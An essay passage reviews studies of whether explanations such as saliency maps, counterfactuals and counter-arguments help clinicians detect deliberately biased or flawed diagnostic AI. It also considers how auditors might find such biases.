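### Whether clinicians notice a bad reason

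Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice when a model relied on the wrong information. Their 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged for each patient whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

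The survey had nine cases. Two came without AI, six came with a model's score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers deliberately biased the model in three of the six AI cases. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, each participant saw one of three biases: a high pneumonia score for every patient aged 80 or over, a high heart-failure score for every patient with a body mass index of at least 30, or a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. About half of the participants also saw a Grad-CAM saliency map whenever a score was above 50.

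The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the maps for the age bias. The bright areas are outside the lungs and reflect signs of age such as low bone density. The researchers had trained the network behind the map to predict age but presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
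| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with maps | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with maps | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the maps recovered about 2 of them, which could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps could have reversed more than half of the drop or made it slightly worse. Most of the drop came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have.

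Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps were supposed to be obvious, since the model was relying entirely on irrelevant areas. The team was surprised when participants did not notice this and disregard the model. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the researchers concluded clinicians may not be able to act as a safeguard against flawed AI. It also reports that two-thirds of participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. An editorial published with the study warned that time pressure on real wards would probably make such errors worse.

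#### Faithful but hard to read

The maps were faithful in the narrow sense that they came from calculations inside the network and correctly showed that it was using areas outside the lungs. But the decisive factor was the patient's age, which the maps couldn't show directly. To work it out, a clinician had to notice the bright bones, remember that bones thin with age, and guess that the network had in effect estimated how old the patient was. A filter that alters the whole X-ray may be even harder to show on a map, because it isn't in any one place.

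A defender of the study can reply that participants did not need to work all this out, because a pneumonia score that depends on bones deserves suspicion whatever the reason. The results are therefore strong evidence against showing saliency maps to clinicians who have had little training in reading them. They are much weaker evidence about a plain sentence such as "this score is high because the patient is over 80", which nobody tested.

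That sentence might not have worked either. Pneumonia is more common in old people, so a doctor could accept age as a fair reason for a high score. She would need to know how the model behaved across many patients, specifically that it gave a high score to everyone over 80.

The maps did not clearly add to the harm of wrong advice, unlike the written rationales that misled medical students and lay people. The maps may have had little effect of any kind. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

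### An experiment that comes close to varying faithfulness

No experiment with clinicians appears to have changed how faithful an explanation was while keeping it equally plausible and medically correct. The closest is part of He and colleagues' insulin study, in which eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases. Their average error, compared with an expert panel's doses, was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 when they saw the network's recommended dose, and 0.89 when they also saw its explanation. The last two figures did not differ significantly.

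For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations so that each factor appeared with another factor's contribution, without telling the clinicians. The AI's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors.

Shuffling made the explanations less faithful, but it also made them medically wrong, and experts checked that none of the shuffled items made clinical sense. The doctors could have reacted to the medical errors without caring what had influenced the network. The measure of benefit also combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop could reflect lower confidence, which is a reasonable response to explanations that make no sense. The experiment does show that some clinicians read the explanations and that bad ones can do harm.

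### Forms that a clinician could use

Instead of using a coloured map, a faithful explanation could name the one or two factors that decided the output, state what would change the advice, or present the evidence against it. Nobody appears to have compared all three in a study of clinicians, but there is some evidence about each.

#### Naming the decisive factors

For the woman's X-ray, a short disclosure would be "mainly the scanner's mark in the corner; the lungs had little effect". Clinicians seem to like this form. In *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), most of the ten interviewees preferred importance scores for each factor over other kinds of explanation. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study also wanted explanations to be short and optional.

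It is less clear that a list of factors leads to better decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave 121 participants an AI's advice along with the contribution of each factor, similar past cases, or figures for the AI's performance. The three groups correctly identified 60% to 62% of the patients who had the infection, so the type of information added to the advice made almost no difference. Participants identified only 10% when they used a standard clinical rule without AI, but the improvement could have come from the advice alone.

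#### What would change the advice

Researchers call this kind of statement a counterfactual explanation. For the woman, it could be "with the corner mark covered, this image would score 15%". A doctor can understand that without knowing anything about neural networks, and an engineer can check it by running the network on the edited image.

Interviewees in *Clinicians' Voice* found that counterfactuals took longer to understand than importance scores but gave more insight. The review of medical imaging describes a randomised study of 118 people in which counterfactual images did better than two highlighting methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and none of those measures shows whether they learned when to reject the advice.

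The wording of an explanation may also matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that gave a single value with ones that gave a range, such as "the advice would change if the result were between 60 and 90". Only people shown ranges relied on the AI significantly more than people shown no explanation, and this effect disappeared when some key facts were hidden from participants.

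Designers also have to choose which change to show. An edited X-ray with both the mark and the consolidation removed would score 10%, but a doctor who compared it with the original would probably attribute the change in score to the consolidation and overlook the missing mark in the corner. A true counterfactual can therefore mislead almost as much as a selective list of findings, unless the software searches for the smallest change that alters the advice. Which change is smallest depends on how the designer measures the difference between two cases.

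#### Evidence against the advice

Software can also present reasons to doubt its own answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) showed users arguments against the AI's advice only when their trust in the AI was high. In every task, this reduced over-reliance, by 10% to 23%, and made final decisions more accurate. Showing the arguments every time helped less, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than if they had seen none. A hospital would therefore need some way to judge when a doctor trusted the AI too much.

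This form of explanation can supply the findings that a persuasive explanation leaves out, but it doesn't have to be faithful. A medical argument for heart failure can be correct and useful even if the network didn't use it. A faithful version would list the findings that lowered the network's score, which might not be the ones a cardiologist would choose. If evidence against the advice helps doctors most, they may need well-informed criticism of the advice more than a faithful account of the model.

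### Explanations that are too complex for the bedside

A critic can object that a truly faithful account would be useless to a busy doctor, because a network's output depends on an enormous number of small calculations and any version short enough to read leaves most of them out. One nurse in Rahman and colleagues' study wasn't sure she wanted an explanation at all, and the researchers concluded that clinicians need explanations less as they become familiar with a tool.

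Faithfulness comes in degrees. The explanation "mainly the scanner's mark" leaves out nearly everything about the network but gives the doctor the information she most needs. Such a short explanation works when one factor dominates. If 40 findings each add 2 points, no short list is faithful, and it would be more honest to state on the screen that no single finding was decisive.

Another reply is that developers and auditors can understand explanations that doctors can't. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that engineers want to understand a model's inner workings for tasks such as debugging, while clinicians care more about whether its output makes clinical sense. It describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. A closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor. Such visits may predict deaths accurately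 at one hospital, but they wouldn't at a hospital where priests visited for other reasons.

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests how to look for such problems. Auditors can check whether characteristics such as age or race have too much influence across all patients, and compare the main factors behind correct outputs with those behind mistakes. The checklist warns that some factors may appear in both groups, in which case the comparison will not identify the cause of the mistakes.

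Auditors would also have had an easier task than the clinicians in Jabbour's study, who each saw three biased cases, mixed with others, and had to diagnose the patients. An engineer could compare the maps for hundreds of patients over 80 and see that one after another highlighted the bones.

But this reply gives up the claim that faithful explanations help a doctor to catch an error in the case in front of her.
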